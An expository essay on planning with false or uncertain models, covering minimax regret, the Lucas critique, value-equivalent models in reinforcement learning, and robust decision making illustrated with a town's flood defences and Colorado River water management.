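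The assumption that exactly half of the silent people would say yes works, even though nobody has a reason to believe it, because half is the midpoint of the possible range. The real share can be at most 50 points away, and the silent people are half the population, so the missing answers can make the prediction wrong by at most 25 points.

Manski then repeated the calculation with a shorter list of possibilities, in which the share saying yes could differ by at most 50 percentage points between people who reply and people who don't. The half-and-half assumption stayed at 0.0620, but the missing-at-random assumption fell from 0.2404 to 0.0673. With the same survey and the same assumption, changing only the possibilities considered made missing-at-random nearly as good as half-and-half, when it had been almost four times as bad.

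A false model can also be harmless because its errors do not change the decision. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, consider a doctor who treats patients aggressively if their risk of illness is above some threshold and otherwise just monitors them. If the threshold is 50 percent and a patient's true risk is 10 percent, a prediction of 45 percent is badly wrong but still leads to the right care. If the true risk is 49 percent and the model predicts 51, the patient gets the wrong care, but this hardly matters because the two options are almost equally good at that risk. Errors are serious when the true risk is far from the threshold and the prediction is on the other side of it.

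Dominitz and Manski tested several models on four equal-sized groups of patients, assuming unlimited data. One, a straight-line model, assumed that risk changes by the same amount from each group to the next. On a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is as bad as death, its maximum regret was 0.34 when the true risks could follow any pattern. That fell to 0.08 when the researchers allowed only patterns in which risk never drops from one group to the next. A model that estimated each group's risk separately had no regret in either case.

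A false model leads to a good decision when the action chosen with it is the best one, or close to it, in every state that might be real. The traveller who assumed a steady 60 kilometres an hour met this condition because every plausible journey time fitted within the margin, but the town that assumes a small rise does not meet it.

### Finding a useful assumption for climate policy

*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applied this method to a much larger problem. Economists who study climate policy disagree about the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a planner marks down future costs. At 2 percent, £100 of damage a century from now counts as about £14 today, and at 7 percent it counts as about 12p. Climate scientists also have several models and no agreed way to choose between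 them.

The researchers combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, into 42 pairs. They found the best policy for each pair, assuming its model and rate were exactly right. They then added a policy of doing nothing and calculated the regret of all 43 policies under each pair. The results supported using a discount rate of 2 percent. The policy that minimised maximum regret kept warming below 2°C, compared with 1900–10, for most of the cost and damage settings they tried.

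A government could therefore plan as if 2 percent were the right rate, although nobody has shown that it is. But the researchers could identify 2 percent as useful only by comparing it with the other rates. The right discount rate depends partly on how much weight people today should give to future generations, so when they chose which rates to compare, the researchers also had to decide which ethical views to take seriously. And the result covers only those six climate models. If the real climate behaves in a way that none of them allows, the policy's regret could be larger than any figure they calculated.

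### Why usefulness depends on a view of the truth

These examples put a limit on the instrumentalist idea that planners can judge a model by its usefulness and leave truth aside. The argument is short:

1. A planning assumption is useful if it leads to an action that has good results.
2. The results of an action depend on which state of the world turns out to be real.
3. The planner doesn't know which state is real, so they have to consider the results in the states that might be.
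4. So nobody can judge how useful an assumption is without some view of what may be true.

Choosing an assumption for its track record still requires a belief about the sea. An instrumentalist might object that if towns that assumed a moderate rise in sea level have always done well, a new town can copy them without any such belief. But their record is a guide only if the sea will go on behaving as it did.

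A planner who has gone through the whole state space may not need an assumption as well. A town that has filled in the table, for example, can build medium defences without assuming a moderate rise. Friedman advised scientists to choose one hypothesis from those that fit the evidence, even if the choice is partly arbitrary. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) objects that Friedman never explained why they should choose only one.

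Still, there are practical reasons to work from a single assumption. Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, notes that planners often see only the estimates that researchers publish, not the data, and that comparing every possible way of using the data often requires too much computation. A town's engineers may similarly need one water level to design to, and "assume a moderate rise" gives them one. That need is a good reason to give engineers a single assumption after someone has compared the possibilities, but a much weaker reason to skip the comparison.

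### Is a rough list of possibilities enough?

The instrumentalist can accept all this and still reply that experts can sort the plausible from the implausible without agreeing on probabilities. Medium defences have the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of a large rise is below 30 percent and the chance of a small rise is below two thirds, so the town does not need the exact figures of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Experts who disagree about almost everything else might accept both limits. With the minimax-regret rule, the town needs no probabilities, only the three states and the losses in each.

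This reply is good but incomplete, because the less the planner relies on probabilities, the more the decision depends on which states are listed as possible. Suppose the chance of a large rise is one in a thousand, and the other two states are about equally likely. If the town lists a large rise as possible, the minimax-regret rule leads it to build high defences, at an expected loss of £60 million instead of about £30 million. If the town leaves a large rise off the list, it would discard high defences, because they are dominated by medium ones, which lose less in both remaining states. The choice therefore depends on whether a chance of one in a thousand counts as "possible", and a rough list doesn't set that threshold.

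A list of possibilities can be too long as well as too short. Manski gives an example from the sentencing of young male offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11 percent of them, and 23 percent of that group committed no new offence in the next two years, compared with 41 percent of those not confined. If the judges had sentenced at random, these figures would favour confining nobody. But judges may well have confined the boys most likely to offend again, so Manski allowed for every possible way each group could have responded to the other sentence. Confining everyone then has a maximum regret of 0.45 and confining no one has 0.55, so the minimax-regret rule favours confining everyone, if preventing new offences is all that matters.

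That recommendation depends on a very generous view of what confinement might achieve. The figure of 0.55 comes from a state in which confinement would have stopped every one of the 89 percent from offending again. If the planner thinks it could have worked for at most 88 percent of them, the maximum regret of confining no one falls to about 0.44, and the recommendation reverses. It is hard to believe that a planner should lock up thousands of teenagers because they cannot rule out that confinement would have worked for the other 12 percent too.

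The hardest case for the instrumentalist is a state that nobody thought to list. Suppose heavy rain swells the river behind the town, and the sea defences trap the water in the streets. The town loses £40 million with low defences, which let most of the water out, £90 million with medium ones and £200 million with high ones. The regrets in this state are £0, £50 million and £160 million. With this state included, high defences have the largest maximum regret of the three, and the town should have built medium ones. Better forecasts of the sea would not have revealed the mistake, because the flood came from the river.

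Leaving a state off the list does no harm if every action has zero regret in that state. An earthquake that would cost the town £300 million whatever it had built is an example. The instrumentalist can therefore say that the list only needs to include states in which the choice matters, but the town had no way to tell whether a state it had overlooked was one of them.

In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) admit that decision theory does not explain how to decide which states are possible. They now consider their earlier advice, to use a "realistic" list of states, too loose. They propose that planners give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, instead of including it or leaving it out, and multiply the regret in each state by that degree. If the town gives a large rise a degree of 0.5 and the other two states 1, the maximum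 regrets become 75, 35 and 50, and medium defences are best. High defences are best only if the degree for a large rise is above about 0.71.

Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to add up to 1, so the town can revise the degree for a large rise without adjusting the others. Using degrees also avoids a sharp line between possible and impossible. But the town still has to choose between, say, 0.6 and 0.8, and experts who could not agree on a probability may find it no easier to agree on a degree.

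Dominitz and Manski suggest allowing for states that nobody has thought of by adding an unnamed extra state and setting limits on how good or bad its results could be. For example, the town might assume that, whatever it has overlooked, no choice of defences could be more than £60 million worse than another. The maximum regrets would then be £150 million for low defences, £70 million for medium and £60 million for high, so high defences would still be best. If the limit were £70 million, medium and high defences would tie. The trapped river would exceed either limit, because high defences lose £160 million more than low ones when the river floods. The town would have needed to know something about its river to set the limit correctly.

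## What goes wrong when a useful model is applied to a different decision?

A planner can also go wrong by applying a model that has worked well for years to a new decision. Suppose a delivery firm chooses between two roads, one that takes 10 hours and one that takes 12. One model predicts 11.5 hours for the faster road and 11 for the slower one. Its errors are small, but a firm that uses it takes the slower road. A second model predicts 20 hours for the faster road and 30 for the slower one. Its errors are much larger, but a firm that uses it always takes the faster road. Then a railway offers to carry the goods in 15 hours. With the second model, the firm switches to the train and takes five hours longer than it would on the faster road. With the first, it stays on the slower road and takes only two hours longer.

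The second model is as accurate as before. It was more useful only because the old decision depended on which road was faster, but the new decision depends on how long the journey takes.

### Why a good record is not enough

Hausman (1992), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, reconstructs the reasoning that makes Friedman's view tempting:

1. A good theory correctly predicts the things it is meant to explain.
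2. So the only test of a theory is whether it correctly predicts those things.
3. So nothing else about the theory, including the realism of its assumptions, matters when judging it.

The second step does not follow from the first. A good used car is safe, cheap to run and comfortable, but a buyer would be wrong to conclude that a test drive is enough and refuse to look at the engine. The engine wouldn't matter if the buyer could observe the car's whole future, but a test drive is only a small sample of it. A mechanic's opinion is most valuable when the car has broken down or the owner wants to use it in new conditions.

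Hausman concedes to Friedman that some faults don't matter, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska, and that a long record reduces the need for an inspection. A friend's old Mustang that has run for seven years without trouble is probably reliable. But anyone planning to drive it from Alaska to Arizona should check the air conditioning, because seven years of driving in Alaska would not have revealed a fault in it.

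In his essay, Friedman was willing to treat cigarette firms as perfect competitors, meaning firms too small to influence the market price, to predict how a permanent rise in cigarette tax would affect prices. The same assumption would have failed during the Second World War, when the government limited prices while costs rose. Perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes, but the real firms made many more, apparently to protect their brands and market shares.

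Friedman thought economists would have predicted this. If so, they would have needed to know something about the firms that they could not have learned from the model's success with taxes, such as how much the firms valued their brands.

### When people respond to the plan

The cigarette firms were much the same before and after the government limited prices, but sometimes a new policy also changes the behaviour that the model describes. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists now call it the Lucas critique.

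Prices tend to rise faster in booms than in slumps. By the early 1970s, the main statistical models of the economy implied that governments could exploit this pattern and keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas showed how the pattern could be real and the policy still fail. In his example, each firm sees the price of its own product rise but can't tell whether customers want more of that product or all prices are rising. Only the first is a reason to produce more. The firm assumes that it is seeing some of each, and produces a little more. For the whole economy, this gives:

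output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, so firms expect 2 percent. In a year with 4 percent inflation, output is 1 percent above trend, and in a year with no inflation, it is 1 percent below. An economist who studies these years will find that each extra point of inflation goes with an extra half point of output. The government therefore permanently raises inflation to 6 percent, hoping to keep output 2 percent above trend. But once firms expect 6 percent, the formula gives 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0, so output returns to trend while inflation stays at 6 percent.

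The value of *k* can change too. If the general price level becomes more erratic, firms will attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less to the rise.

These errors can be large. Two other economists, Hall and Jorgenson, had estimated how tax changes affect firms' spending on equipment, assuming each change was permanent. But governments often want an investment tax credit to be temporary, so that firms bring their spending forward. Lucas calculated that a credit that was usually off for five years and then on for one could have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one, although he expected that modeling delays more realistically would lower that figure somewhat.

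Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors, which helped them predict the next few quarters. That success was no evidence that the equations would still hold after a change of policy. Keynesian economists replied that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other causes. They may be right, but that would not undermine the general argument, because how much people adjust to a policy will differ from case to case.

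For the town planning its flood defences, this means asking which things in the model could change in response to the plan. A wall will not change the sea level, but it may lead developers to build behind it, an effect that even a perfect record of past floods would not show. If the town's damage estimate assumes 1,000 houses and the wall attracts another 1,000, a flood that comes over the wall will do about twice the expected damage.

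### Models that predict only what matters

Planners can rarely compare a model with the truth, but researchers who train computers to play games can, because they have the real game. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many agents also learn a model of the game and use it to try out moves before making them.

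*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that a reinforcement learning agent's model needs to predict only what matters for planning. In a maze where the left and right rooms are both three steps from the exit, a model that mixes up the two rooms still gives the correct distance to the exit from each, so an agent that only wants to leave loses nothing. If someone then puts a prize in the left room, an agent using this model to reach it will go to the right-hand room instead.

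The formal definition uses one step of planning. For a policy π and a function *v* that gives each situation a value, the agent calculates:

Tπv(s) = E[r + γ × v(s′)]

Here *s* is the current situation, *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. E is the average over the actions the policy might choose and their possible results. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions if they produce the same answer for every pairing of a policy with a value function from those sets.

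Adding policies or value functions to the sets further limits how a model can differ from the true one. In a maze with 10 rooms and 4 possible moves, describing fully where each move may lead takes 360 independent numbers. By a formula that Grimm and colleagues proved, requiring a model to give the right answers for 4 sufficiently different policies and 5 sufficiently different value functions leaves at most 200 of those numbers undetermined. With 10 such value functions, none are left undetermined, so only the true model passes. So a false model can be perfect for a short list of decisions, but not for every possible decision.

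In small test problems, Grimm and colleagues found that agents with value-equivalent models generally did better than agents whose models were trained to predict the next situation, especially when the models had little capacity. They also used the value-equivalence principle to explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing system that *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced. MuZero's model predicted rewards, values and good moves instead of the next picture on the screen. The system played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and beat the previous best results on Atari video games.

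He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, then tested MuZero's models on unfamiliar strategies. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted with the rewards in the real game.

Predictions for the agents' own strategies were very accurate over short stretches but got worse over the 5 to 10 steps used in training. A second test covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. In all three games, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also badly misjudged the better strategies that the same agents learned later.

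This matters most when someone uses the model to look for a new plan. MuZero normally directs its search towards moves the agent already tends to choose. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, searching with the learned model did much worse than searching with the real rules in Cart Pole, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The guidance had kept the search where the model was accurate.

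These results come from three games without randomness and one type of agent, so they may not apply to every learned model. But they show that a change of strategy can cause problems even when the rules stay fixed and nobody reacts as Lucas's firms did. Searching for the best plan creates a further problem, because the plan with the highest predicted value is often one whose value the model has overestimated.

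### Can better training solve the problem?

*VPFlow* (2026) still uses value equivalence to plan with imperfect models, but as a precaution it penalises policies that move too far from the training data. This is sensible for a robot with plenty of data, but less helpful to a government facing something new, because every available plan may be far from past experience.

Another approach is to train the agent on more goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents trained on a rich enough set of goals must contain a single, accurate model of their environment, even if they weren't explicitly trained to learn one. The paper also gives a way to extract that model. In a simple environment of four connected rooms, one goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly when the result of each move was certain. It took 4 goals when wind could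 push the agent off course and 20 when the agent might be teleported.

Agents trained on just four goals for a simulated robot arm, all about position, contained a model good enough to plan for goals about speed. This result is more encouraging than the MuZero study's, and it fits the mathematics of Grimm and colleagues, because a model that must serve many different uses has less room to be wrong. However, the test changed only the goals, not the physics of the arm.

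The training method can also introduce errors. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual MuZero-style score is biased against models that include chance, because it adds a penalty for the spread of the model's predictions. Suppose an action leads to a value of 0 or 100 with equal chance, averaging 50. A model that reproduces these odds exactly has no error in its average but gets a penalty of 2,500. A model that always predicts 40 has a squared error of 100 and no penalty, so it gets the better score. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting an estimate of the spread. They also show that a model without chance can be good enough when only the average matters, as a model that always predicted 50 would be here. But someone deciding whether to insure against the 0 would need to know about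 the spread.

Researchers in business and logistics have developed a similar idea, called decision-focused learning. They train a model directly to reduce regret, rather than training it to predict accurately and then using its predictions to choose (*Gen-DFL*, 2025). *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) explains that they do this because more accurate predictions do not, in general, lead to better decisions. Such training might produce a model like the delivery firm's second one.

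*3D-Learning* (2026) reports that decision-focused models still struggle when conditions differ from those in training, and proposes training them for the worst case within a range of conditions around the data. Someone has to choose that range. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) instead updates the model after each decision, once the real costs are known, and gives the first mathematical guarantees for doing this as conditions change. This method needs frequent feedback, and a town that builds one sea wall in a century gets very little.

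### Models that nobody can check

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) distinguishes "weather-like" tasks from "climate-like" ones. A weather forecaster makes a prediction every few hours and soon finds out whether it was right. Someone predicting the climate of 2100, or what would happen if Greece left the euro, may get only one attempt, and the answer may come long after the model is obsolete. Thompson and Smith use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world where the model is perfect. People enter it when they treat the share of simulations with some result as the real probability of that result.

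They especially worry about what they call a "Big Surprise", an important event that the model cannot produce. Running the model more times can't reveal how likely such an event is. For example, many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, so a banking collapse like that of 2007–08 may have been impossible in those models.

Adding detail to a model may not solve the problem, and can even make the model less accurate. In chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly, a slight error in the equations can eventually make a forecast badly wrong even if the starting measurements are perfect. Thompson and Smith call this the Hawkmoth Effect, after the Butterfly Effect, which concerns errors in the starting measurements.

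Thompson and Smith offer two solutions. In weather-like tasks, planners should keep testing the model on new cases and stop using it where it fails. They helped a network of aid charities do this, and found that forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan were reliable several days ahead, early enough to act. They advise the charities to ignore a forecast that contains no useful information, even if it is the best available.

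In climate-like tasks, planners have to rely on expert judgement about how far to trust the model. For its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took the range containing 90 percent of its model results for global temperature in 2100, and its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. If the same correction applied to a town's sea-level forecast, with the risk split evenly between the two ends, a wall built to the top of the range would have about a 17 percent chance of being too low, instead of 5 percent. If the resulting flood would cost £60 million, the expected damage would rise from £3 million to £10 million.

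Nobody can check the experts' figure of two thirds either. But keeping the model's figure is also a judgement, because it assumes that the model has no important faults. Climate scientists at least have past climates and well-tested physics to guide them.

Planners have much less evidence when a technology has no precedent. Before the first nuclear explosion, physicists calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere. With no record of similar explosions, they had to rely on their understanding of the physics, like inspecting the engine in Hausman's example without a test drive. A forecast of how a new technology will change society depends on how people, firms and governments will behave, and Lucas's argument is a reason to expect that behaviour to change with the technology.

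Planners can still get some of the quick feedback that weather forecasters get by predicting things they can check soon, such as how many firms will adopt the technology next year. Failed predictions would be a good reason to distrust the model, but successful ones would be weaker evidence in its favour, since the forecasters Lucas criticised were also good at predicting the next few quarters.

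## Can planners agree on a decision without agreeing on a model?

Two councillors can disagree about how far the sea will rise and still vote for the same sea wall. Suppose one expects a small rise and wants to save money, while the other expects a large rise and worries about floods. Both might accept a modest wall on foundations strong enough to carry a higher one later.

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, is a method for finding plans like this. Planners who use it look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. The method is the main alternative to planning on a single useful assumption.

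### Starting with the decision

For the town planning its flood defences, the method would work like this:

1. The town proposes a strategy, such as medium defences, and says what result it would accept, such as total losses of no more than £65 million.
2. Analysts run the strategy through many combinations of assumptions. If they try five values each for sea level, storm strength, building costs and the number of new houses, they get 625 combinations. Each one is a possible future.
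3. The analysts search the results for the conditions in which the strategy fails. They might find that nearly all the failures involve both a large rise in sea level and many new houses behind the wall.
4. The town revises the strategy to deal with those conditions, perhaps by restricting building behind the wall, and the analysts test it again.
5. The town compares the trade-offs between the remaining strategies, such as higher costs against fewer failures, and chooses one.

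The second step is an example of exploratory modelling, which means running a model to learn what follows from different assumptions rather than to predict what will happen.

Planners can reverse the "predict-then-act" order that RAND's researchers object to by starting with an action and asking what would make it fail. They then only need to argue about the assumptions that affect the choice. Helgeson gives the example of a study of Boston's reservoirs. The researchers started with the goal of fully meeting demand for water with 95 percent reliability, and worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the system miss it. Climate scientists then only had to judge whether Boston's climate would be too dry to meet the goal, which was much easier than forecasting it in detail.

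In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe an early use of the method in climate policy. Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 possible futures, then worked out which beliefs would favour which policy. The combination was better for anyone who thought it at least moderately probable both that climate change would do serious damage and that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions, for example because technologies get cheaper as more people adopt them. Someone who thought serious damage fairly likely could therefore support the same policy as someone who thought it almost certain.

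### A water agency in California

In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves a fast-growing part of Southern California, planned to use 75 percent more groundwater by 2025. It also planned to use more than six times as much recycled wastewater, about 70,000 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres). The agency was confident that the plan would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but had not considered how climate change might affect it. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers tested the plan.

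The researchers used projections from 21 climate models, which suggested that summers would almost certainly be warmer by 2030, but winter precipitation might rise by about 10 percent or, more probably, fall by up to 20 percent. They turned the projections into hundreds of possible weather sequences and combined these with different assumptions about factors such as how much water would soak into the ground and how quickly the agency would finish its recycling programme. For each future, they added up the costs of supplying water and of any shortages over 35 years. They treated any total above $3.75 billion as unacceptable. That limit was within 20 percent of what the plan would cost if all the agency's assumptions held.

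In 200 futures with declining precipitation, the plan broke the limit nearly 120 times. In one of them, it cost $5.3 billion, including $1.9 billion for shortages. A statistical search found that the plan was likely to become this expensive only if three things happened together:

- precipitation fell a lot;
- climate change had a large effect on imported water;
- less water soaked naturally into the local groundwater basin.

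The researchers then compared nine plans: the original, four that added measures immediately, and four that could also add measures later. In the plans that could change, the agency would track its supply reserve, the gap between supply and demand. If the five-year average fell below a set level, the agency would capture more storm water and do more to improve efficiency. Adding this rule to the original plan cut failures from about 120 to 30. Adding every measure immediately eliminated almost all the failures.

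RAND did not tell the agency which plan to choose. Doing everything at once gave the most protection, but it might take too much staff time and political goodwill. The agency used the results to explain the benefits of its existing plan to its partners and to argue for the stronger measures. It was also fortunate, because it expected many local supplies to become cheaper than imported water, so acting early would save money as well as reduce the risk.

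### Preparing for an assumption to fail

Robust decision making usually needs a computer model. An older RAND method, assumption-based planning, needs only a plan and people willing to look for its weak points. James Dewar and his colleagues developed it to help the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps. They can be applied to the military assumption from earlier, that the navy will control the sea by the ninth day of a campaign:

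| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Find the assumptions that would force a significant change of plan if they were false | The troops' supplies will come by sea, so the plan depends on controlling it |
| Identify those that a plausible event could make false during the period of the plan | Enemy submarines might survive the first week |
| Choose signposts, which are observable signs that an assumption is becoming more or less safe | More than three submarines are still active on day five |
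| Plan shaping actions, which make a failure less likely | Send more anti-submarine aircraft |
| Plan hedging actions, which prepare for a failure | Land the troops with two extra weeks of supplies |

The first step is harder than it looks because planners do not write down everything they assume. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind a new Army concept for fighting future wars, eight of them unstated. One of those eight was that American long-range weapons would work well against the enemy. If they did not, the concept would be in serious trouble.

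To find out which assumptions might fail, the researchers asked 16 people at RAND to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep and having to work out what the Army's job now was. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, such as whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible and important.

A good signpost is hard to misread or fake. Dewar and colleagues give an example from the oil company Shell, which was considering an expensive platform for the Troll gas field. The case for building it assumed that gas prices would stay high, but they could collapse if Western Europe dropped an informal agreement to limit the Soviet share of its oil and gas markets to 35 percent. Shell's planners therefore identified people who might open up the Soviet economy, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist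 Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, which was a warning that the price assumption might fail.

Some assumptions may fail without warning. Dewar and colleagues mention the anti-tank weapons that came as a surprise in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. If planners might get no useful signpost, they need to start hedging straight away.

Assumption-based planning lets planners keep useful assumptions. Dewar and colleagues left validity out of their definition of an assumption because they wanted to examine even the ones that people regarded as facts. A commander can plan on controlling the sea by day nine without being sure of it, provided someone is watching the submarines and the troops have enough food if the assumption fails. The method still requires judgements of likelihood, because somebody has to decide which failures are plausible.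 If the list gets too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest shortening it by considering both the importance of each assumption and its probability of failing.

### Deciding when to change course

An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of actions with rules for moving from one to the next. A trigger point is the point at which planners must move to the next action.

Suppose the town builds medium defences on stronger foundations, so that it can raise them later. The defences work until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres, and raising them takes ten years. If the sea could rise by as much as 1.5 centimetres a year, it could rise 15 centimetres during the work, so the town must start when the rise reaches 45 centimetres, which is the trigger point.

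If the stronger foundations cost £5 million and raising the wall costs another £40 million, the new option compares with the old ones as follows (in £ million):

| | Small rise | Moderate rise | Large rise | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low defences | 10 | 70 | 210 | 150 |
| Medium defences | 30 | 30 | 130 | 70 |
| High defences | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Medium, raised if needed | 35 | 35 | 75 | 25 |

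The flexible wall has by far the smallest maximum regret, even though it is not the best choice for any of the three rises. A town that compared only the best wall for each forecast would never have considered it.

Flexibility is useful only if the town acts in time. The trigger point depends on an assumption about how fast the sea could rise. If the town assumed 1 centimetre a year, it would wait until the sea had risen 50 centimetres before starting to build. If the sea then rose at 1.5 centimetres a year, it would reach the 60-centimetre limit more than three years before the builders finished. A future council might also refuse to pay. The town would then lose £135 million in a large rise, £5 million more than if it had never bought the stronger foundations.

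### When the dispute is about who pays

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people, and seven American states share it under a 1922 agreement. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes a project in which the states used the method together to look for ways to make their water supply less vulnerable. The federal government later used similar methods to prepare new rules for the river's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, to replace those that expire at the end of 2026.

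The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency responsible for the reservoirs, judged each option by how well it met its goals across a wide range of river flows, and by the flows at which it was likely to fail. It took this approach because future flows are deeply uncertain, according to *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026). For the final study, analysts simulated each option with 400 sequences of river flow, according to a conference abstract from RiverWare (2026).

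The states still failed to reach a deal by the federal deadline in February. KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) describes an increasingly bitter dispute between upstream and downstream states. Under the government's preferred option, the three downstream states could face compulsory cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet, while the four upstream states would have only voluntary targets totalling 200,000.

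In August, the government imposed a framework that lasts until 2036 and lets it issue new operating rules every two years. National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) reports that the first rules cut the downstream states' annual use by 1.25 million acre-feet and that Nevada sued within days. The government could adopt this adaptive plan without choosing one forecast of the river's flow. But testing a plan against 400 possible flows instead of one can't settle who should go without water. Robust decision making is most helpful when people want similar results but disagree about how to get them.

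### Does counting futures bring probabilities back?

Critics can object that robust decision making implicitly uses probabilities. Suppose the town calls a wall acceptable if its regret is no more than £20 million. Ordinary medium defences pass in a small or moderate rise, and the flexible wall passes in a moderate or large one, so each passes in two futures out of three. If the analysts split "large rise" into "large" and "very large", with the same losses in both, the flexible wall passes in three futures out of four and looks more robust. If they split "small rise" instead, ordinary medium defences look more robust. Either split breaks the tie, though nothing about the sea has changed. Counting the futures equally has much the same effect as giving them equal probabilities, so splitting one doubles its weight.

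Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply for planners who test their strategies against many probability estimates instead of many futures. If exactly one estimate is correct, weighting them equally does produce a hidden probability. For example, a traveller who gives equal weight to a 2 percent and a 20 percent chance of a jam has in effect settled on 11 percent. But some philosophers think that when the evidence is vague, the right attitude is the whole range, and no single figure is correct. The weights are then not chances of being correct, and the traveller has no reason to average the figures.

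Mogensen and Thorstad admit that this reply may not persuade everyone. Researchers who use the method often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests there is a correct figure to find. The reply helps planners who count futures even less, because exactly one future will happen.

In practice, planners do better to pay less attention to the number of failures. The California researchers tested only futures with declining precipitation, so nearly 120 failures in 200 did not mean that the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing. Learning which three conditions together would make the plan too expensive was more useful, because the agency could then ask experts about them. Still, the researchers also compared the nine plans by counting their failures, and a different selection of futures could have changed that comparison.

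The selection can also leave out the futures that matter most. According to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough*, some experts and water managers objected that the flow estimates in the government's draft did not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change. Even a very long list can omit important futures. If the town's model leaves out the river, none of the 625 futures will show the sea defences trapping floodwater in the streets.

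### How good is good enough?

Robust satisficing means choosing the strategy that gives an acceptable result in the widest range of circumstances. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso proposed it in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011) as a standard of rational choice for cases where maximising expected value may be self-deceptive. Planners must set a threshold for "acceptable", and their choice can determine which strategy is selected. If the town accepts losses of up to £65 million, high defences pass in all three futures and the flexible wall in two. If the limit is £50 million, high defences fail in all three, while the flexible wall still passes in two.

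Mogensen and Thorstad argue against the seemingly simpler rule of dropping the threshold and choosing the strategy that is *best* under the most probability estimates. They treat each estimate as a voter. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent prefer taxes alone. The combination wins. But if someone offers two versions of it, with larger and smaller subsidies, its supporters may split 30–30 and taxes alone will win. This could happen often, because planners can divide almost any policy into versions. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, so supporters of the combination can vote for both versions.

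This defence works only if the threshold stays fixed when the options change. Researchers who use robust decision making often define "acceptable" by regret, which can change with the options, as it did when the developer offered to buy the seafront. With a fixed limit on losses, that offer would not have changed which walls were acceptable.

Mogensen and Thorstad also think a fixed threshold is better suited to catastrophes. If runaway warming were about to make the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, every available policy might have zero regret, but the result would still be a catastrophe.

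They acknowledge that a voting method with no threshold might be better still. A threshold also hides how badly a plan fails. In the California study, a future costing $3.8 billion and one costing $5.3 billion each counted as one failure. A plan with 30 narrow failures could therefore look worse than a plan with 20 disastrous ones. Planners can reduce this problem by comparing the size of the failures as well as their number, but then they must decide how many small failures are as bad as one large one.

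### What if the likeliest future happens?

A robust plan may cost more than necessary in the future that people most expect. If a small rise is the most likely, the town will probably find that the flexible wall cost £25 million more than low defences. Residents may reasonably object to paying for unused foundations. The usual answer is that the foundations were a kind of insurance, which can be worth buying even if it never pays out. But insurance can also be too expensive, so the town needs some idea of how likely a large rise is.

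The town may not need a precise figure for the chance of a large rise. The flexible wall costs £5 million more than ordinary medium defences if the rise is small or moderate and saves £55 million if it is large, so it has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of a large rise is above 1 in 12. Experts who put that chance at 10, 20 and 40 percent can all support the wall. If one expert says 5 percent and another says 30, they still disagree about what to build, but the town knows it has to settle whether the chance is above 1 in 12.

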